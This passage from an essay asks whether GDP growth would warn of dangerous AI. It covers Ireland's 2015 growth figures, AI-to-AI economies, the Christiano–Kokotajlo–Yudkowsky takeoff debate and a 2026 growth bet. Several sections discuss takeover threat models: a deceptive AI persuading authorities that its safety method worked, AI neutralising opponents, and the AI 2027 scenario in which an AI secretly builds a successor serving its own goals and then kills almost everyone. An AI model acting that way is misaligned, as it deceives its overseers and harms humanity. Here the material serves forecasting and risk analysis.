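Forecasters can detect a shift somewhat sooner than the formula implies, because they look at more than one series. The formula gives 13 years for a shift of about 1.4 points, the size of the mid-1990s shift, but economists accepted that one after about five because they could also see investment in computers soaring and computer prices collapsing. But recessions cluster bad years together, which makes real data less informative than the formula assumes. The bell curve also doesn't account for wars and recoveries, so even a year of 15 per cent growth would confirm fast growth but not its cause.

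High thresholds are therefore easy to confirm, but forecasters have to wait for them. Suppose trend growth starts at 2 per cent and then itself rises by 40 per cent each year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 10.8% | 15.1% |

The economy crosses a 15 per cent growth threshold in year 6, when output is already 55 per cent larger than in year 0. It crosses a 5 per cent threshold three years earlier. But the United States also grew more than 5 per cent in 2021, while recovering from the pandemic, and with trend growth of 2 per cent, ordinary variation would produce a false alarm about once in 25 years. A forecaster could reduce that risk by measuring growth from the previous peak in output, or by requiring two consecutive years above 5 per cent. The economy would still meet the two-year requirement two years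 before it crosses the 15 per cent threshold.

The six years start only when output begins to accelerate, and the AI responsible could have existed, and been dangerous, for years before that.

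## Whose output counts: Ireland in 2015 and an economy of AI firms

A country's output can grow far too fast for noise or revisions to explain while little changes for the people who live there. In July 2016, the Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) put Irish GDP growth in 2015 at 26.3 per cent, a rate without precedent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That was far above a 15 per cent threshold and less than four points short of Davidson's 30. Other Irish figures looked like those of an ordinary good year:

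| Ireland, 2015 | Change |
|---|---|
| Real GDP | 26.3% |
| Real household disposable income | 4.6% |
| Household consumption | 4.5% |
| Employment | 2.6% |

The income figure comes from the OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016), which attributes most of the GDP growth to multinational companies that had moved their intellectual property to Ireland, largely because of its low corporate taxes. The government told the Irish parliament that the changes behind the figures did not directly affect citizens' jobs or wealth (Oireachtas, 2016).

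### How a patent moves GDP

Suppose an Irish company sells phones for €100 and pays a Chinese contractor €30 to make them. The patents belong to a sister company in a third country, which charges the Irish company €60 in royalties. Ireland's contribution to output is the remaining €10. If the group then moves the patents to Ireland, the royalties stop and Ireland's contribution becomes €70, although the same factory is making the same phones.

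| | China | Ireland | Third country | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents held in the third country | €30 | €10 | €60 | €100 |
| Patents held in Ireland | €30 | €70 | €0 | €100 |

World output doesn't change, because Ireland's output rises by as much as the third country's falls. This holds only if the third country's statisticians were already counting the royalties.

*Global Production and Economic Globalization* (Connolly 2017) attributes most of a €300 billion increase in Ireland's capital to a few very large companies that moved their entire balance sheets there. It also reports that Ireland's trade surplus rose from €35 billion to €70 billion as Irish-based companies sold more goods that contractors had made abroad. None of this broke the accounting rules. The OECD points out that GDP would have risen just as much if an Irish firm had bought the patents.

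A trained AI model is at least as easy to move as a patent, so a small country could record explosive growth because an AI company transferred its models there. A large country's growth figures are much harder to distort this way. The increase in Ireland's output in 2015 equalled about 0.3 per cent of US GDP.

### Ireland's modified national income

Economists often account for foreign-owned companies by using gross national income (GNI), which is GDP minus what foreigners earn in the country plus what residents earn abroad. But Irish GNI also rose 24.1 per cent in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

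Depreciation explains most of this. If the relocated patents earn €50 billion in a year and lose €30 billion in value, statisticians record only the remaining €20 billion as the foreign owners' profit. The other €30 billion stays in Irish national income, although no Irish resident receives it.

A review group chaired by Philip Lane, the governor of Ireland's central bank, therefore recommended a modified measure, GNI*. It removes depreciation on relocated intellectual property and on aircraft that Irish companies lease out, and the income of companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. GNI* was 55.4 per cent of GDP in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office.

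GNI* was designed to measure the size of the Irish economy and is less reliable for measuring growth in a single year. In the revised series in the Central Statistics Office's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*, it rose 8.8 per cent in 2015 at current prices but fell 1.6 per cent in real terms. That implies inflation of almost 11 per cent, although the prices households paid rose less than 1 per cent. Other countries don't publish GNI*, so the Central Statistics Office (2023) recommends net national income, which removes all depreciation, for international comparisons.

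### "Growth in what?"

Ireland's statisticians had to decide which country output belonged to, while Anton Korinek asked whether it belongs to people at all. Korinek refereed Davidson's report and later helped set the productivity threshold. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he says his first reaction was to ask "growth in what?" He calls world output anthropocentric because it counts only final goods, which people either consume or invest to produce more for people later.

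An AI system running in a data centre also uses up goods. Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes Korinek's comparison: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". National accountants treat the food as final consumption but the electricity as an intermediate input, so most of what the AI uses from day to day does not add to GDP.

Korinek imagines two islands. People on one sell oil to AIs on the other, and the AIs, whose technology becomes twice as good every year, sell services in return. If those services are 3 per cent of what people buy, doubling them adds only about 2 percentage points to the human island's growth, and higher energy prices offset part of that gain. By the AIs' own measure, their island's output almost doubles each year. In 2021, one of his central scenarios was an AI take-off alongside a relatively stagnant human economy.

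Korinek (2018) had already modelled both people and machines as entities that use up resources and supply work. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* finds that an economy consisting only of machines is possible. Because the things machines need get cheaper faster than the things people need, growth is faster when measured using the prices of what machines need. The "AI GDP" figures he and McKelvey published in 2026 are close to an estimate of the second island's output.

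### When AI firms trade with each other

The example puts the AIs on an island that human statisticians can't see. In practice, AI firms would probably be registered in countries that already compile national accounts. Suppose a US computing firm sells $100 of computing to a data firm. The data firm uses it to prepare a data feed, which it sells for $150 on a three-month licence to a third firm, whose AI agents turn it into something worth $200. GDP depends on what that final product is:

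| What the agents produce | Total sales or output | Intermediate inputs | Investment | Consumption | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service for households | $450 | $250 | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| A new AI model that the firm will use for years | $450 | $250 | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| A month's planning for the computing firm | $450 | $450 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Highfill and colleagues applied the same rules to their AI code generator, which they treated as an input because its licence lasted only three months.

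In the last row, the data firm and the agents' firm each add $50 of value, but the computing firm spends $200 to sell $100 of computing, and its loss cancels their gains. If all three firms did a thousand times as much business with each other, GDP would still be zero. The firms also couldn't make a profit as a group, so they would need outside money to keep going.

GDP can even fall if an AI firm outbids households for $10 billion of electricity and uses it for calculations that nobody buys and that have no lasting use. Consumption falls by $10 billion, and no other part of GDP rises. But if the firm describes the calculations as research, statisticians record their $10 billion cost as investment, so GDP stays the same.

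This choice between an input and an investment explains why two accounts of a machine-run economy differ on GDP. In Korinek's scenario, GDP stagnates. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect rapid GDP growth that could hide people's loss of economic power, with almost all activity eventually serving AI operations such as building computing infrastructure and performing calculations that mean nothing to people. If AI grows by building data centres, robots and power stations, Kulveit and colleagues are more likely to be right about GDP, because accountants record all of these as investment whatever their purpose. Korinek's prediction fits better if AI improves mainly through software running on much the same hardware, and little of what it does reaches people.

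### Fast growth without more consumption

Suppose people consume 80 of an economy's 100 units of output and the other 20 are investment. Consumption then stays flat while machines build more machines, and investment grows 50 per cent a year at constant prices:

| Year | Consumption | Investment | Output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 80 | 30 | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 45 | 125 | 14% |
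| 3 | 80 | 68 | 148 | 18% |
| 4 | 80 | 101 | 181 | 23% |
| 5 | 80 | 152 | 232 | 28% |
| 6 | 80 | 228 | 308 | 33% |

The economy passes a 15 per cent threshold in year 3 and a 30 per cent threshold in year 6. By then output has tripled, but people still consume the same amount as at the start. They might be saving for a much richer future, as families in fast-growing Asian economies did, or they might have lost control of the machines, and a growth threshold can't distinguish the two. In a takeover scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the AI decides how much to save, and output could grow 20 to 30 per cent a year.

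Consumption might even fall. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the gap between growth in output and growth in the income that supports consumer spending. Workers spend most of their wages, but owners of capital spend a smaller share of their profits, so moving income from workers to owners can reduce spending while output rises. The effect is weaker if competition forces firms to cut prices as their costs fall.

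People can also become better off without GDP growth. If AI made machines so cheap that the same economy needed to invest only 10 units instead of 20, people could consume 90 units instead of 80, a rise of 12.5 per cent with no growth in output. Or, in the reverse of Ireland's experience, residents of a country that produced no AI but owned shares in foreign AI companies could become much richer while its GDP stayed the same, because their dividends would count towards national income but not GDP.

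### Would AI have an economy of its own?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think a separate AI economy is unlikely. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said it would be much more efficient for AI to use existing markets and supply chains than to "set up shop on some island". Erdil and Besiroglu had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and Patel is one of its investors.

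They don't expect integration to preserve people's share of the economy. Erdil thinks AI systems will eventually do the vast majority of the work and could receive almost all the income. He argues that they would then gain little by taking what people had left, and would harm themselves by breaking the rules that let everyone trade. Patel replies that the East India Company also traded within India's economy and relied on Indian labour, and still took over. Besiroglu thinks a negotiated settlement is more likely than a war, but a settlement between such unequal parties could leave people with very little.

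*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes something in between, a "sandbox economy" of digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. It could never be sealed off completely, because then it would have no value to people. The paper uses "permeability" to mean how much events inside and outside the sandbox affect each other, and proposes safeguards to limit it.

If AI firms are integrated into the economy, buying from ordinary suppliers and filing ordinary accounts, statisticians can record what they do. But the accounts might not show who benefits. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect most of the gains from AI to go to a small group of owners unless governments redistribute them, and consider the possibility that AI itself will control some of the income. They point out that income going to an autonomous AI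 has the same effect on inequality within a country as income going to foreigners.

That suggests a version of Ireland's solution that leaves out the income AI systems keep. If output grows from 100 to 130, growth is 30 per cent by the usual measure. But if a quarter of the new total goes to AI systems that keep it for their own purposes, people's income falls by 2.5 per cent, from 100 to 97.5. Statisticians would struggle to calculate this, because an AI might control a company's money while people still owned the company on paper. Under the international rules, statisticians are already supposed to look past legal title to whoever bears the risks and receives the rewards, but those rules were written for people and companies.

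### Choosing a measure

World output is the measure least distorted when firms move profits between countries, but the leading country would probably cross a growth threshold before the world does. A forecaster who wants early warning should therefore watch a large country and check that its gains aren't offset by losses elsewhere. The choice between national and world output also determines whether to compare growth from AI with the steady growth of the leading economies or with the long acceleration of world output.

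Output per person doesn't show who receives the income. If output rises 30 per cent and all the extra income goes to the richest 1 per cent of people, average income rises 30 per cent but the median (the income of the person in the middle) doesn't change. Gains from AI could be very uneven, because few people own much of the capital that would earn them. Growiec and colleagues cite a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for US income before redistribution and more than 0.9 for ownership of listed shares, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything.

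Counting AI systems as people would greatly change output per person. Suppose a country has 340 million people and 340 million AI workers. In one year its output doubles and the number of AI workers triples to 1,020 million. Output per human has doubled, but so has the combined population, from 680 million to 1,360 million, so output per person hasn't risen if AI workers are included. An economy that grew only by copying its AI workers could therefore expand enormously without crossing a per-person threshold. The count would also be arbitrary, since a company can run one AI model as a single copy or as a million. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* avoids the problem by counting only humans.

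| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI greatly increased production somewhere? | Total output of a large leading country | Relocated profits and war booms can raise it |
| Has it done so across the world? | World output | Slow adoption elsewhere delays the signal |
| How much is produced for each human? | Output per person, counting humans only | It can soar while most people gain nothing |
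| Are typical people better off? | Median household income or consumption, after inflation | Both can stand still during a machine boom |
| How much of the economy still serves people? | Household consumption as a share of output | It also falls in an ordinary investment boom |

The OECD recommends household income or consumption for judging living standards, and neither moved much in Ireland in 2015. For someone worried about people losing economic power, the share of output that households consume is a more useful measure than growth. In the United States, this share has been fairly stable at around 70 per cent, according to Kulveit and colleagues. In the machine-building economy above, it falls from 80 per cent to 26 per cent in six years. A fall of a few points would be weak evidence of this loss, since an investment boom like China's also lowers the share while people remain in charge.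 A fall to 26 per cent would be much harder to explain as ordinary saving, particularly if it continued after the new machines were supposed to be producing returns.

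## Christiano's doubling test and Kokotajlo's objection

Household consumption's share of output would show people's loss of economic power only as it happened. Anyone trying to prevent that loss needs an earlier signal, and growth can provide one only if AI speeds up the economy before AI becomes dangerous. AI researchers disagree about whether this will happen in their debates about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having a modest economic effect to far exceeding human ability.

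In a 2018 post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test under which takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years (about 19 per cent growth a year) before it first doubles within one year (100 per cent). He expected the same pattern at lower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling (9.1 per cent a year) before any two-year doubling (41 per cent).

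Here is an economy that passes the test and one that fails it:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual path: growth | 5% | 8% | 12% | 17% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Gradual path: output (start = 100) | 105 | 113 | 127 | 149 | 186 | 260 | 429 | 858 |
| Sudden path: growth | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Sudden path: output (start = 100) | 103 | 106 | 109 | 114 | 120 | 133 | 166 | 331 |

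On the gradual path, output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, before the one-year doubling in year 8. On the sudden path, output grows only 52 per cent in the four years before year 8, so takeoff is fast. Growth on the sudden path still reaches 25 per cent in year 7, within Cotra's range for transformative AI. Crossing her threshold therefore wouldn't guarantee the years of warning that Christiano's test checks for.

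"Slow" is relative here, since even the gradual path goes from 5 per cent growth to 100 per cent in seven years. Christiano argued that AI would have large effects on the world well before it became overwhelmingly powerful, so governments and researchers would be preparing in a world that had already changed a great deal.

The test has some support from history. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The industrial revolution was not such a case, so a fast takeoff would be the first in about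 5,000 years. But the earlier case coincides with the start of farming, one of only two great accelerations in the record, and there are no good output figures for it.

### Why weaker AI might transform the economy first

Christiano expects growth to speed up gradually, mainly because companies want to make money. He expects someone to build AI that makes the economy grow perhaps 50 per cent a year before anyone can build AI that makes it grow 100 per cent, probably by some years. He argues that if a developer can raise enough money to train AI that could take over the world, somebody could have spent half as much six months earlier on weaker AI that transformed it, and collected the profits in the meantime.

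People who expect a fast takeoff often compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large, yet humans build nuclear power stations and chimpanzees build almost nothing. They argue that a small improvement in AI might bring a similar jump. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. If some general reasoning ability is very valuable, he argues, developers will include a crude version of it as soon as they know how.

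He applies the same reasoning to AI research. Before AI can improve itself in a day, it should be able to do so in a month, and before that it should help human researchers work twice as fast. Progress that used to take a year would take six months, then three. The weak point in the argument is the assumption that more useful models will raise output. Steadily better models produce steadily faster growth only if people deploy each one widely before a much better one arrives.

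### Growth and danger as separate effects of AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who carried out the historical check for AI Impacts, came to reject the test. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be when an AI seizes power, when developers deploy it, when they finish training it, or years before that. He expected people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

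His argument starts from the claim that faster growth would be an effect of AI's capabilities. Little else seems likely to speed up world growth much within twenty years. The point of no return would also be an effect of AI's capabilities, but perhaps of different ones. Each effect follows its own cause after a delay, which one can write as

growth accelerates at G + g

point of no return at P + p,

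where G is the date when AI becomes able to speed up growth, P is the date when it becomes able to cause a point of no return, and g and p are the delays that follow. The point of no return comes first if

P − G < g − p.

Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to speed up economic growth, but regulation, reorganisation and factory construction delay the effect by six years. AI able to take control arrives in 2031 and needs one year to do so, which puts the point of no return in 2032. The economically useful AI arrives three years before the dangerous AI, but growth doesn't accelerate until 2034, too late to serve as a warning.

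Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are closely matched. That is right, but uncertainty about the dates doesn't make either order more likely. If the gap between the events is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of four years, growth has a 31 per cent chance of accelerating at least two years before the point of no return and the same chance of accelerating at least two years after it. To show that the point of no return is likely to come first, Kokotajlo needs reasons to think that taking control is quicker or easier than transforming an economy.

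Kokotajlo gives several examples of how AI could have decisive effects before it accelerates economic growth. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction or an army could afford it. Political and military campaigns can also be quicker than building factories. An AI might not even have to win a campaign. If its developers' safety method had failed, it would only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, and influential people would probably be saying so already. People could cause the same result by using AI to win arguments against further precautions.

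In other cases, AI's economic effects might come too late. Rival powers could keep their best systems secret instead of selling them, so economic output would stay normal while the balance of power shifted. Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe, which may be easier than speeding up the whole world economy. Research could also move so fast that developers build a dangerous successor while customers are still learning to use the previous model.

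These routes make it plausible that the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, but Kokotajlo doesn't estimate a probability for any of them. Several also depend on AI being able and inclined to deceive people, which is a separate dispute. Kokotajlo accepts that growth could accelerate at the same time as the point of no return, or years earlier.

### Two cases where the test gives the wrong answer

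Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn, AI systems are varied, people take the risk seriously, many projects are competing, and the world is visibly changing. He then described two futures in which Christiano's test gives the opposite answer from his definition.

In one scenario, new technology takes years to affect world output, but a deceptive AI needs much less time to neutralise its opponents. Weaker AI is already very profitable, and people are alarmed by the pace of research. There have been warnings, and many companies are competing. By Kokotajlo's conditions this is a slow takeoff. But the point of no return passes while growth is ordinary, and growth then jumps from 3 to 300 per cent a year, so the world fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

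In the other, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but too expensive to do most people's jobs. Growth rises slowly as costs fall, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This scenario passes the test, although the four-year doubling comes after it is too late to act.

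The high price in this second future might not last. If a worker costs $50 an hour, the price of the AI has to fall 200-fold to match. Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, and at that rate the AI would match the worker in about two years. Holding growth back for longer would take the other obstacles Kokotajlo mentions, such as a shortage of computers and legal restrictions on the AI.

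### European conquest and the growth record

Kokotajlo also gives a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth didn't pick up strongly until about 1850. He thinks it was already clear in 1700 that Europeans would dominate the world and that other peoples could do little to change that. Christiano had compared a slow takeoff to the industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the roughly 350 years between the first conquests and rapid growth would shrink to between 3.5 and 35 years.

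Conquest could also be quick. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, had examined three commanders who won control over large populations within a few years, including Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two. He warned that he was not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. Most of the fighters on Cortés's side were local allies, and smallpox killed vast numbers of people. An AI might also exploit allies and disorder, but the Spanish example doesn't show that a small technological lead is enough without them.

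The claim about growth is more doubtful. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that growth in the leading countries was already unusually fast by 1700. The commenter used population as a guide, because before modern times extra output mostly fed more people:

| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
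|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14 per cent a year was fast if it lasted. Between 5000 BC and AD 1000 it would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000 times, when the population actually grew perhaps 50 times. Kokotajlo replied that 1700 was about when an observer would first have noticed a new kind of growth, and that the point of no return had already passed. But he agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, and said the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

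The table does give Kokotajlo some support. Spain conquered most of its American empire in the sixteenth century, but its population growth hardly changed over the following two hundred years. Britain's growth rose much more, although its empire was still small. Someone watching national growth rates would have picked out Britain rather than Spain, which was doing most of the conquering.

European control was also limited in 1700. The Mughal empire ruled most of India, China was independent, and Europeans held little of Africa beyond parts of the coast. They took much of this territory after industrial growth had begun, often with industrial weapons. The precedent therefore works well for the Americas but much less well for the world as a whole.

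The output figures are too uncertain to give a precise date. Asterisk's *GDP: We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* explains that the Maddison Project, a standard source for historical output, takes all its estimates for AD 1 from a single study of the Roman economy. For the century before AD 150, that study had one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt. Figures for 1700 are better, but the argument depends on differences of a tenth of a percentage point in annual growth.

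### Would useful AI come before dangerous AI?

Christiano thinks growth is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. Countries with larger economies can usually build more weapons, and AI that is good enough at design and planning to win a war should also be valuable to companies. The atomic bomb is one exception. The United States spent about $2 billion developing it when the country's economy produced more than $200 billion a year. The bomb transformed military power without any visible effect on growth.

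A related reply is that AI could be useful in many more ways than it could take over the world, so some growth should come before a takeover. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration, by which he means world growth of about 9 per cent a year or more, might require AI to automate something like 30 per cent of the tasks people do. He thinks that by then AI could easily have learned enough to cause at least one kind of point of no return.

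Davidson later put numbers on this disagreement. He expected AI to be able to perform more than 60 per cent of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85 per cent, before it could disempower humanity. Automating 6 per cent would add about $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He gave a 15 per cent chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it was adding $3 trillion a year, though he called this estimate especially shaky.

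On Davidson's numbers, useful AI very probably comes first, but it might not show up in growth statistics. Three trillion dollars is about 2.5 per cent of world output. If AI took five years to add it, annual growth would rise by only half a percentage point, which forecasters would struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation. The money would be much easier to see in AI companies' sales.

Christiano's strongest reply to the argument about delays is that AI could shorten them. Kokotajlo reports that, when they discussed the essay, Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy a model and speed up the economy before anyone built a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but didn't change his mind. This is probably their central disagreement, since the length of g in the formula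 determines how much warning growth can give.

Defenders of the test can also say that output is measurable, whereas nobody publishes a figure for the distance to the point of no return, and people might not recognise that point even after passing it. Kokotajlo prefers a definition that captures what matters, even if it is vague, to a precise one that doesn't. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to worry about, but people who disagree about AI also need predictions that can be shown to be false.

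### Ordinary growth until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, goes further than Kokotajlo. In a debate with Christiano in September 2021, he said he mainly expected growth of about 5 per cent a year until "everybody falls over dead". He thought governments and institutions would stop earlier AI from changing the economy much. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is for testing and approval, so faster design would hardly help. Similarly, better AI architects wouldn't get many more houses built where the law prevents building.

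On this view, AI affects output only once it is powerful enough to get around such obstacles, and by then it is also powerful enough to kill people. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where engineers can make gradual improvements and still get a sudden change in the result. The reaction dies out if each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, but grows without limit if it causes 1.001.

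Christiano answered that much of the economy is open to improvement, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers, and that some countries would allow it even if others didn't. He added that not every business would have to adopt AI. Google was about 1 per cent of the US economy, he said, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 per cent. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* argues that the same obstacles could keep growth low while people had very powerful tools for reducing the risk, because rules that keep AI out of housing and medicine probably wouldn't keep it out of AI safety research.

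Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow 10 per cent in some year before a catastrophe, though perhaps too late for the warning to help. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would count in Christiano's favour if AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. But no result could count in Yudkowsky's favour until the world ended. If he is right, a year of 3 per cent growth is equally likely whether disaster is one year away or fifty, so it isn't evidence that disaster is far away.

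### How the forecasts have fared

Neither side moved far after the debate. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reports that Christiano still put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Kokotajlo put it at 70 per cent in the ordinary sense of the term and about 85 per cent by Christiano's test. The 15-point difference is his allowance for futures in which people see AI coming but this doesn't show up in economic growth.

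*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, follows the order of events he had defended in 2020. In the version that ends badly, an AI in late 2027 secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals. The successor spreads through government and business, the economy grows extraordinarily fast, and people are delighted. In 2030, the successor kills almost everyone. Growth would cross any of the proposed thresholds before the killing, but only after people had handed over control.

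Forecasters who look only at output can easily miss that order. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plotted world output per person up to 2050 for five published views of AI, ranging from modest growth to an intelligence explosion to human extinction. On a chart like this, an intelligence explosion that goes well and one that ends like *AI 2027* could follow the same line for years.

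By late 2026, the evidence was mixed. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano had picked an early sign for each of their views: large increases in output for Christiano's, and an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, for Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance of gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano less than 4 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That result alone should shift the odds between the two forecasters at least fourfold in Yudkowsky's favour. But it is weak evidence about growth, because Christiano had also said that AI might win gold well before it had a massive economic effect.

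Christiano's prediction about investment has held up better. He expected AI companies' soaring valuations to fund trillions of dollars of research and equipment, which Yudkowsky said was almost impossible under his own model. Spending on AI has since grown enormously, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US revenue from AI services more than doubled in 2025, to $164 billion. If revenue kept growing 2.4-fold each year, it would pass Davidson's $3 trillion in about 2029.

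World growth has not sped up, which is a problem for anyone who accepts Christiano's test and also expects very powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo had pointed out that if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output should double over 2025 to 2028 and double again in 2029. After growth of little more than 3 per cent a year in 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 to double from its 2024 level by the end of 2028.

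According to Kokotajlo, Christiano and Cotra mostly took this tension as a reason to expect powerful AI later, while he took it as a reason to expect a fast takeoff. Cotra has since moved her forecasts for AI's abilities many years earlier, and growth has stayed ordinary. This favours Kokotajlo's reading but doesn't refute Christiano, because his test can't be settled until output first doubles within a year, and growth could still rise before AI becomes dangerous.

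### Market value as an earlier signal

Kokotajlo considers the stock market value of leading AI companies a significantly better measure than world output, though still not a great one. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can rise before hospitals adopt any software or companies build any factories.

Anthropic is an example of how large the difference can be. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. It went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its value had risen about 28-fold in 20 months, while world output had grown 5 to 6 per cent.

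The company's value is also a noisy signal. Fortune reported that the shares fell below their offer price within a week, putting the company's value under $1.5 trillion, and that by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price, or about $2.2 trillion. AI's abilities surely didn't change that much in two weeks. A single company can also gain value by taking customers from its rivals, so a forecaster would do better to add up the value of all the leading developers.

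Market value misses some of the same things as growth. A government project has no share price, and a company that kept its best system secret might be undervalued. Share prices are also a poor guide to the chance of catastrophe, because an investor who expects to die with everyone else can't profit from being right. A 28-fold rise means that investors expect AI to be very profitable, which is consistent with both a safe transition and the first few years of *AI 2027*.

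### Timing the automation of tasks

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson instead measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could do all of them. This measures what AI can do rather than how the economy responds, so slow adoption doesn't affect it directly.

His best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective computation, which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms. If effective computation grows by a factor of k each year, takeoff lasts

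ln 10,000 ÷ ln k years.

That gives 5.7 years if k is 5 and two years if k is 100, which is roughly the range Davidson considered. Assuming developers build such AI by 2100, he gave a 25 per cent chance that takeoff would last less than one year, 50 per cent less than three years, and 80 per cent less than ten.

Davidson also estimated how long people would take to use what AI could do. If AI remained under human control, he expected its use to take about ten years to rise from 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent, whereas its ability to do them would take about three. Customers would need time to adapt, workers would resist, and governments would be cautious. If AI escaped human control, those obstacles might stop mattering, and its effects could arrive faster than its abilities had grown. Davidson would therefore expect growth figures to lag well behind AI's abilities while humans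 stayed in control, but the lag could end abruptly if they lost control.

No statistical agency measures the share of tasks AI could do. Surveys and usage data show which tasks people give to AI, but people often check and correct the results. It takes judgement to decide whether AI could "readily" do a task without human help, just as it does to decide whether a system meets Cotra's definition.

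Davidson's measure of takeoff may also start too late for someone worried about the point of no return. He expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy, so it would be doing more than 20 per cent of that research by the time it could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in general. Timing takeoff from the research tasks alone would give an earlier start, and he thought takeoff would then probably last longer, with only a 30 per cent chance of taking less than three years.

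## The 2026 bet on 15 per cent growth and other questions that resolve on output

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled in 2021 to find a bet about growth that suited them both. In August 2026, five people agreed on one in about two days on the social network X. Under their contract, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, one side wins if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. GDP per person is roughly $70,000 in 2017 dollars, so it would have to rise by more than $10,000 in a year.

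The contract consists of three separate bets:

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | | $240,000 |

The side betting on fast growth wins four dollars for each dollar staked, so both sides break even on average if fast growth has a 20 per cent chance (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Moll presumably puts the chance much lower, since Moll and Imas wrote a few weeks later that even 10 per cent growth was extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also took Moll's side, but called the disagreement genuine.

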